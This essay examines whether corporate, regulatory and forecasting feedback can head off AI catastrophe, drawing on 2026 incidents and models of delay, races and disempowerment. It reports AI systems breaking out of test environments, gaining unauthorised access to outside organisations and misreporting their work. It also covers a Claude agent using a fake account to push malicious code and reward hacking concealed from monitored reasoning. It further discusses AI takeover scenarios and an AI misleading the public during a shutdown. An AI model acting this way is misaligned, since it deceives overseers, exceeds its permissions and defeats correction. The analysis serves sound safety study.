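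OpenAI had a second reason to slow down with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company added safety tests and paused activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later it released Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations.

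OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack. It gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, tried this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI turned its usual safeguards off. Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehavior without becoming trustworthy in general.

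The improvement proved fragile. On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". On 28 September Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had abandoned Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

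This time the response came before the public could use the model, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so users probably waited only about a month longer than planned for an improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

Cancelling a release also does little to prevent the danger described in AI 2027, which starts while a company is using its newest AI for its own research. OpenAI has partly addressed this by requiring Astra and similar models to pass an alignment test before internal use. That test could matter more than the cancelled release if it can catch a model that is hiding its goals.

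OpenAI faced pressure from politicians and employees as well as fear of another attack. TechSpot notes that the company announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against firms that refused to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Both pressures may have acted as negative feedback, though it is hard to tell how much either contributed.

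Anthropic responded differently to a similar incident. During testing, one of its models received internet access by mistake and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In August the company said its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but outsiders could not easily check this, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedman expected the length of any slowdown to depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

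Competition can weaken even a company's written rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Such a rule is understandable, since a careful company that falls far behind has little influence. But if every company has one, they could all loosen their safeguards after a single careless release.

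### The European Commission's questions

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from developers of advanced models, evaluate the models and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that would use these powers had 36 people.

The Commission first used them in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It didn't name the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*,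 the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision might slip to January. In the nearly five months since the attack, OpenAI had restarted its large training run, released Astra, abandoned one successor and released another.

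Part of that delay won't recur, because the Commission had no enforcement powers in July. Companies also have a legal duty to answer its questions, and it can fine those that don't. A company that expects questions may be more careful in its next test. But there is no public evidence yet that the questions have led a company to change a model or stop a training run.

The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. Real-world testing isn't exempt, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption does apply, the Commission's powers would begin only when a company puts its model on the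 market, which could be too late for a danger that starts in the laboratory.

Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should update the Act to cover such cases. The Commission proposed the original law in April 2021, more than five years before these enforcement powers began. An amendment might be quicker, but probably not quick enough to govern the next few generations of models.

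### Roads, principles and the Pentagon

Regulators can act much faster when a fault is easy to see and they already have the power to stop it. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. By Waymo's account, the state acted before the fault had injured anyone. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

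Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of market and regulatory feedback for visibly unsafe products. But the most visible fault may be a poor guide to the total harm. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that advantage holds on freeways, passengers who switch to ordinary cars could be in more danger. California may still have been right to insist on a repair, because a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet.

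Britain has so far responded with a proposal. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, and on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense because a British law alone would have little power over American and Chinese companies, but it also means that British developers have no new legal duties while the talks go on.

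The US government has also resisted limits on how it uses AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

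A developer that wants to limit how governments use its AI now risks losing military business or spending months in court. The government had its own security argument, and some people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how the military uses AI, so this case doesn't show that the government opposes safety in general. But a model that assumes governments only restrain AI would get this case wrong. Buterin considered people close to the military the main source of risk, and expected them to push hard for exemptions from any treaty.

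### What 2026 can and cannot test

In response, OpenAI changed how it trained and monitored its models and withheld one model from the public. California changed where an existing product could operate. The Commission has obtained information that may lead to further action. Britain has so far only announced its plan, and OpenAI has only pledged to support international standards for when AI development should slow or stop. The letter on "pacing" AI development that the leading companies signed in the summer is also just an announcement unless a company slows down because of it.

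The quickest responses came from those who could stop the activity themselves. OpenAI could pause its own training without establishing a legal breach, and California could restrict Waymo without a new international agreement. The Commission had to ask for evidence first, and may have to argue about whether the law applies. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to start again, and it decided itself when its safeguards were good enough. An outside regulator would be slower to act, but might be harder to rush into allowing a restart.

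These few cases, nearly all from the second half of one year, are not enough to estimate how often people respond in time. They also became public because somebody noticed a problem. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI's researchers saw that GPT-6.1 Astra was being dishonest. If a model had hidden its goals well enough to pass the same tests, OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel it, and nobody could have counted the case as a failure to respond.

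People could also recover from the harm in all of these cases. Hugging Face could cancel its stolen credentials, OpenAI could repair its test environments and Waymo could keep its cars off the freeway. None of the AI systems is known to have interfered with the people deciding how to respond, whereas the AI in AI 2027 does. None of the cases involved mass unemployment, which would do its damage gradually and which no single company could end by pausing a training run.

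## When does feedback fail to prevent catastrophe?

In the 2026 cases, people saw the problem, had the power to stop the activity and could repair the damage. Even with worried citizens, competing firms and active regulators, a catastrophe can happen if their response comes too late, corrects the wrong thing or weakens as the danger grows.

### A response that arrives too late

Suppose a harm doubles every 4 months and a response takes 24 months to work. The harm doubles six times before the response takes effect, so it is then 64 times as large. If it doubles every 24 months instead, it is only twice as large. To keep the faster harm from exceeding a safe level, people would have to start responding by the time it reached 1/64 of that level, when few of them might have noticed it.

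In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed a version of the logistic equation with a delayed brake:

dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − d)/K)

N(t) is the current size of the harm, and r and K are again the growth rate and the ceiling. The brake depends on N(t − d), the size of the harm d months ago, so people are always responding to outdated information. Hutchinson was thinking of animal populations. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) mentions that the ecologist Robert May fitted the equation to laboratory blowflies, whose numbers rose and fell repeatedly.

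The outcome depends on r multiplied by d. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (Rao and Preetish, 2012) identifies three cases near the limit K. If the product is below about 0.37, N approaches K smoothly. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, N overshoots K and settles after smaller and smaller swings. Above 1.57, the swings never die out. *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025) recounts that mathematicians needed more than 60 years to prove that N always settles when the product is at or below the upper threshold, however far from K it starts.

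Since r is about 0.69 divided by the doubling time, the harm approaches K smoothly only if the response comes within about half a doubling time. The table shows the equation's results for a harm that doubles every 4 months and starts far below K.

| Delay | r × d | Highest level reached | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.35 | Never exceeds K | Settles at K |
| 4 months | 0.69 | 1.07 times K | Settles at K |
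| 8 months | 1.39 | 1.7 times K | Settles at K after larger swings |
| 12 months | 2.08 | 3.2 times K | Keeps swinging |
| 24 months | 4.16 | 24 times K | Keeps swinging violently |

A harm that doubles every 24 months and meets a 24-month delay has the same product of growth rate and delay as the second row, so it overshoots by only 7%. For AI, the first peak probably matters much more than any later swings. The equation assumes that the brake is always strong enough eventually. Nobody has measured r or d for an AI catastrophe.

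Paul Christiano's case for slowing AI development relies on a delay in responding to problems. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

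Christiano also thinks AI companies need better security before they can slow down safely, because otherwise a rival could steal their models or methods and race ahead. He estimates that fixing this would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If it takes twelve months, the companies would finish at about the time he thinks superintelligence could arrive. He therefore wants them to stop improving their training algorithms now, though he admits few people agree.

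In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility. He considers a plan bad if it requires more time than that, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Uncertainty about the growth rate is a reason to shorten the delay in either case.

People can shorten some delays in advance. Stock-market circuit breakers take effect automatically because regulators agreed on the rule beforehand. AI can also help the people who respond. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that it could make lawmaking easier and reduce the work it takes to participate. If 18 of the 24 months go on research and drafting, which AI makes ten times as fast, and the other six go on consultation and votes, the response now takes 7.8 months. A harm that doubles every 4 months grows about fourfold in that time, instead of 64-fold over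 the full 24 months.

But if the same AI also cuts the harm's doubling time to 2 months, the harm grows 15-fold during the delay. If AI doubles the speed of both the harm and the response, the product of r and d stays the same, so the overshoot is just as large. AI therefore reduces the overshoot only if it speeds up the response more than the harm. A pause or slowdown in AI development would instead reduce r, which would give slow institutions more time without requiring them to change.

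### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs in response. This kind of trial and error works only if people survive the error and still have the power to act on what they learned.

Suppose a company releases ten AI systems in a row, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure. If people can recover from the first failure, it shows the company what to fix, and later systems can be safer. If they can't recover, the series has about a 40% chance of ending in disaster. Earlier successes don't by themselves reduce the risk from the next system, and they may even make the company careless.

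A loss of control doesn't have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People have overthrown dictators who once seemed secure. Anyone who argues that an AI catastrophe would be irreversible has to explain why people couldn't recover in a similar way.

Christiano's explanation is that AI systems would be much stronger than any human opposition. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that, in the takeover Christiano describes, anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. AI systems that ran their own factories and weapons wouldn't need the soldiers and officials a human dictator relies on, who can refuse orders or change sides.

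The point of no return could also come before any visible harm. Mowshowitz defines it as the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice, and lists it separately from a takeover visible to everyone. People who waited for clear evidence of a takeover might get it only after they could no longer act on it.

One reason for hope is that smaller failures may come first. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent used a fake account to make the code look reasonable. The institute found out, and developers now have a real example to study.

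If AI abilities improve gradually and systems often misjudge their chances, some will probably try something harmful before they can succeed. But a system that judged its chances well would have a reason to behave until it was strong enough. The systems that fail early would then be the less dangerous ones, and fixing them might not fix the rest. Small failures are most useful when they have the same cause as the large ones and developers remove that cause. Removing only the visible symptoms may be worse than doing nothing.

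### A signal that hides the problem

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a common form of cheating, called reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, it might change a test so that its faulty program passes.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, described a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

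- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, the number that did not appear in the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

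This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any production model. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less reliable but not useless. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run.

Christiano argues more broadly that training rewards models for getting high scores, not for helping people. Usually the easiest way to get a high score is to do the task well. But if a grader checks a program with ten tests, a model can get full marks either by writing a working program or by recognising the tests and printing the expected answers. If the developers notice and penalise the cheating, they encourage honest work but also cheating that is harder to notice, and they can't tell from the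 score alone which they got.

Testing a finished model has a similar weakness. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. He also worries that an AI could mislead the public during a crisis. If a government tried to shut down a dangerous system, people might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Some could defend the AI, and public pressure, normally a form of negative feedback, would then delay the response.

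Christiano's warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 was based partly on this argument. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. These are personal judgements, and Christiano hopes that governments will slow AI down.

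The best protection against a misleading signal is a second signal that training doesn't affect. Google found the silent shortcuts because it could compare the model's reasoning with its solutions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Researchers are also trying to measure training pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which parts of training make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait.

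These checks stay reliable only if developers don't train models to pass them. That takes restraint, because a developer who finds a new sign of cheating will be tempted to penalise it immediately.

### Races and costs that fall on others

An organisation can gain by ignoring accurate feedback. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that firms may use AI that makes more mistakes than people if it is cheaper, particularly when somebody else pays for the accidents. Competition can then force more careful firms to follow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* gives the example of a company that would like to keep its human staff but can't afford to once its rivals have automated.

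Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. In one version, each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of care, both between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winning team's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus that team's level of care.

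The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, e. At e = 0, a team is just as happy if a rival builds a safe AI. At e = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own, each team's best choice is

care = 1 / (n × e)

or full care if the formula gives more than 1. With e at 1, two teams each choose a care level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e is only one half, two teams take full care and there is no disaster, but five teams still have a 60% chance of one.

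The race can get more dangerous when every team can see how skilled the others are. A leader that is only slightly ahead knows that its rival could overtake it by cutting corners on safety, so it cuts them first. With e at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five.

This model illustrates well how feedback can fail even when everyone understands the danger, because no one in it wants a disaster and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. The percentages are less useful, since they would fall if skill mattered more than cutting corners, and an enmity of 1 seems extreme when a disaster would also kill the team. The model also has no regulator, and the teams can't make agreements.

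Real companies can make agreements. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it. The companies would still have to check on each other and worry about competitors outside the agreement. In the model, the race gets worse when companies know each other's skill, but to keep an agreement they need to know how careful their rivals are. Inspectors could therefore do more good by checking companies' safety measures than by publishing the companies' latest capabilities.

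### When institutions stop needing people

In the delayed logistic equation, feedback keeps its strength as the harm grows. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that AI could weaken the feedback itself. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people can no longer put pressure on institutions by withholding labour or consent. This could happen without any AI trying to seize power.

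If people do 80% of the work, a general strike stops most of the economy and the government has to negotiate. If they do only 5%, the government can wait for the strike to end. A government also has a reason to keep its citizens employed and reasonably content when its revenue comes from taxes on wages. If that revenue comes from a few AI companies instead, it has a stronger reason to please those companies.

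*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises how Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to three parts of society. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their role in making decisions. In culture, AI produces much of what is read and watched, and may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with little democratic participation. Each change makes it harder for people to correct the next one.

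*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests the process could start before AI can replace people completely. Workers would first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams got more done, firms would have a reason to prefer them even if their work reflected people's values less well.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. An AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Institutions that protect people have the same problem if they survive only because the AI would lose more than it gained by breaking them. A law could still bind the AI after people have lost their bargaining power, but somebody would have to enforce it. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them, so it must be aligned too.

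In a more encouraging worked example from the model, a small group of people controls something the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, the group stays better off than it would be without the AI until the AI is almost independent. This kind of leverage could therefore last a long time, though everyone else would have to trust the group. But because the leverage works until nearly the end, people would have little warning that it was about to fail.

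*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents should act through companies owned by people, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the profits from automation, especially to those who lose their jobs. Pensions show that this can work. Most retired people no longer sell their labour, but democracies still pay their pensions, partly because they vote.

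Pensioners rely on institutions that are still run by people, who mostly expect to grow old themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a future in which people keep formal authority but have lost real influence. Voters might choose between candidates whose information, advice and policies all came from the same AI systems. The right to vote is therefore enough only if voters can still understand a decision, challenge it and have officials carry out their choice.

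The usual objection to trend extrapolation also applies to gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for important work, people would keep much of their leverage. A gradual process also gives people time to act before they lose that leverage. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose measuring people's loss of influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. These measures would be much easier to pass while governments still depend on voters' work and taxes.

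### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Forecasters usually study one danger at a time, but the same officials, courts and hospitals may have to deal with several at once. The philosopher Adam Bales calls a set of interacting harms a polycrisis. He argues that AI could cause many problems, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and wider access to biological weapons, and that together they could do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

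Bales describes four ways in which these harms could reduce a society's ability to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich and powerful people could protect themselves from many of the harms, and so have less reason to do anything about them.
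- Disinformation and rapid change could make it harder for people to agree on what is happening.

Suppose a first round of harm weakens institutions enough to let through a second round half as large, and each later round is half as large as the one before. The total is twice the original harm. If each round is 90% as large as the one before, the total is ten times the original. If each round is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. A modest loss of institutional capacity can therefore greatly increase the total harm if each round would already be nearly as large as the last.

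Bales assumes at first that no single group dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow and that AI agents don't have unlimited ambitions. Even so, he thinks a polycrisis could end in extreme concentration of power, or in a world where competing AI systems make most of the important decisions. No group could easily refuse on its own to hand over decisions to AI, because it might lose out to groups that did hand them over. A polycrisis would also make a deliberate AI takeover easier, because AI systems might already hold a lot of power and people would be less able to recognise the danger and organise against it. The AI would need less capability and ambition than it would to defeat a society that wasn't in crisis.

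Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately concentrates on cases where the harms outweigh the benefits, so we can't infer from his argument how likely such cases are. He also acknowledges that the interactions could instead reduce harm. Governments could use AI to become more effective, and a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other kinds of harm. If every unit of harm prompted a response that prevented half a unit, total harm would be two-thirds of what it would otherwise have been.

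An accident is more likely to lead to useful changes, such as new laws, while institutions still have the staff, money and public trust to act on it. After several years of emergencies, the same accident might lead only to arguments about who was at fault.

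## How do forecasters model society's response?

Whether people act before a disaster depends partly on what forecasters have told them, so a forecast can change the risk it describes. Suppose a respected panel announces a probability p of an AI catastrophe, and governments take more precautions the higher p is. Say the true risk is then

risk = 0.5 − 0.4p

If the panel announces 50%, the precautions cut the risk to 30%. If it announces 30%, governments relax their precautions a little and the risk is 38%. Only one announcement, called a fixed point, matches the risk it produces. Setting the risk, 0.5 − 0.4p, equal to the announced probability p gives p = 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. The panel could also find this value by repeatedly announcing the latest risk, and its announcements would go from 50% to 30%, 38%, 35% and then 36%.

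Some responses to a forecast make every figure the panel could announce wrong. Suppose governments act only if the panel announces a risk of 30% or more, and acting reduces the risk from 40% to 5%. Announcing any figure of 30% or more then results in a risk of 5%, while announcing anything lower leaves the risk at 40%.

The cause is the sudden jump at 30%. If the chance of action instead rose steadily, from zero at an announcement of 20% to 100% at an announcement of 40%, the panel could correctly announce about 27%. But it would have to know beforehand how governments would react, because it couldn't find that number by trial and error. If it started at 28%, its next announcements would be 26%, 29.5% and 23%, with each swing larger than the last.

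Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, worked out when a public forecast of a commodity's price can be correct even after people react to it. Herbert Simon did the same for election polls that year. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both analyses showed that a correct forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. If the announced probability is plotted along the bottom of a square and the resulting risk up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting risk.

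The proof doesn't show how to find the crossing. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster would need to know every relevant relationship, including how far people will believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

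Sometimes more than one forecast could come true if published. When people copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, publishing a forecast can make it come true. If AI companies race only when they expect their rivals to race, "they will race" and "they will hold back" could each prove correct if published, and publishing the first could do real harm by setting off a race.

Most forecasts of AI risk probably have much less influence than the panel in these examples, but some reach powerful people. *AI 2027* had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

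### Why past responses can mislead

Forecasters who use governments' past reactions to predict future ones can go wrong for a reason the economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, is that people take policy into account when they make decisions, so a pattern measured under one policy may disappear under another. For example, higher inflation had for years tended to go with lower unemployment, and some governments hoped to create jobs by tolerating more inflation. But once workers and firms expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and it stopped creating jobs.

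Suppose AI companies voluntarily report 20 serious incidents a year, and a government starts ordering a month-long pause after each report. A forecaster who extends the old pattern would predict 20 pauses a year. But the companies might respond by testing more carefully or by no longer looking for incidents, and the forecaster can't tell which from the old reports.

The critique also applies to Schubert's examples of averted disasters, because officials may do less if they conclude from those examples that somebody always steps in.

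Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what limits them, since these should change less than their behaviour does. That would mean estimating how much a company loses by falling behind in AI, or how many votes a politician gains by restricting AI. Such estimates are hard to make, but they give a forecaster some way to predict reactions to a law that doesn't exist yet.

### Forecasts that state their condition

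A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting what will happen if people don't respond. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its timelines assume AI progress as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it hadn't been clear about this before. Its documents had implied that the timelines allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, although some of its forecasters had assumed no such delays.

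*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts because they let a forecaster warn people and still predict accurately. The essay also suggests that estimates of AI risk differ so much partly because people assume different responses from society without saying so.

Anyone who wants the overall risk has to combine the conditional figures. Suppose the risk is 40% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the two are equally likely. The overall risk is

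0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The total falls to 16% if the chance of a slowdown is 80%, and rises to 34% if it is 20%. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give very different estimates of the risk.

These conditional figures don't necessarily show how much good a slowdown would do. Governments are more likely to slow AI down when it looks dangerous, so slowdowns may happen mostly in the worst situations. Suppose AI is equally likely to be visibly dangerous or to look safe, with these invented figures:

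| | Visibly dangerous | Looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 80% | 20% |
| Risk with a slowdown | 20% | 5% |
| Risk without a slowdown | 60% | 10% |

A government that guaranteed a slowdown in both situations would face a risk of 12.5%, and one that ruled it out would face 35%. But averaged over both situations, the risk is 17% if a slowdown happens and 20% if it doesn't, which makes a slowdown seem to matter very little. People who use conditional forecasts to choose a policy need the first comparison, so forecasters should ask what would happen if a government imposed a slowdown whatever the circumstances.

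A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition holds. The condition in the AI Futures Project's forecast may never fully hold, since OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. If full coding automation arrives later than forecast, someone will have to estimate how much of the delay came from such pauses. Forecasters could make this easier by stating in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

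### A scenario with the response written in

A scenario can describe society's response step by step. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) tell a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend the plan but don't expect governments to follow it. On its *AI 2040* site, the AI Futures Project describes the effects shown after governments adopt the plan as predictions, so that part of the story is a conditional forecast.

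*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plan. In 2029 the two countries agree to stop all new training runs. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country inspects the other's sites. Training resumes in 2030 with nearly all research made public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, governments stop increasing its capabilities while researchers work on alignment.

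Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and may try to thwart it. The scenario therefore models how China or a chip smuggler would react, but it assumes the American response. One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario was missing an option, since an American government that believed in superintelligence might simply take over the AI companies.

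The team estimates the chance of an American response separately. According to Hamamoto, five of the six authors put the chance of Plan A at 3% to 15% and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25% to 50%. The interview summary gives 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain the difference.

Eli Lifland also estimated a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A, compared with 25% in a race, though with little confidence in the exact numbers. On those figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the race to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by almost 5 points. Making Plan A somewhat more likely could therefore be worthwhile even if it will probably never happen.

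The authors wrote a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The story does reveal side effects, such as factories continuing to make chips while research slows down. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, warns that if the deal then collapsed, the new race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. In the interview, Kokotajlo said the racers might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. To address this, the plan proposes building new data centres where the rival country could easily destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Either government seems unlikely to agree to that, but the story at least makes the difficulty visible.

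A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, objected that the format locks in its assumptions and looks more coherent than reality. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's Office for Science, reduces this problem by presenting several scenarios together. Within a month of publishing Plan A, its authors had come to think it might be better to start with American regulation and seek an international deal afterwards.

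If no deal happens, that won't prove the recommendation wrong, but governments could test parts of the plan without a treaty. In the story, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. A government could hide some chips in its own country and see whether inspectors find them.

### Models in which richer societies buy safety

Economists have put the response into equations. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society in which technology makes people richer but can also endanger them, and which can give up some consumption for safety. In simplified notation, the yearly risk of catastrophe is

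risk = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of output that people consume, and k is a constant. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a similar formula.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume the same share of output, the risk doubles. If they cut that share by 40%, they still consume 20% more than before technology doubled, and the risk is 28% lower. If β were only 1, they would have to give up the whole gain in consumption to keep the risk from rising.

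A richer society has two reasons to choose more safety: an extra dollar of consumption matters less to it, and it has a better future to lose. To isolate the first reason, suppose that the value of survival is fixed and that doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. A society that already spends something on safety should then respond to a doubling of technology by cutting x by 37%. Consumption still rises by 26%, and the risk falls by 21%.

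A poor society may spend nothing on safety, so its risk rises as technology improves. Once it is rich enough to pay for safety, the risk can fall. Economists call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality.

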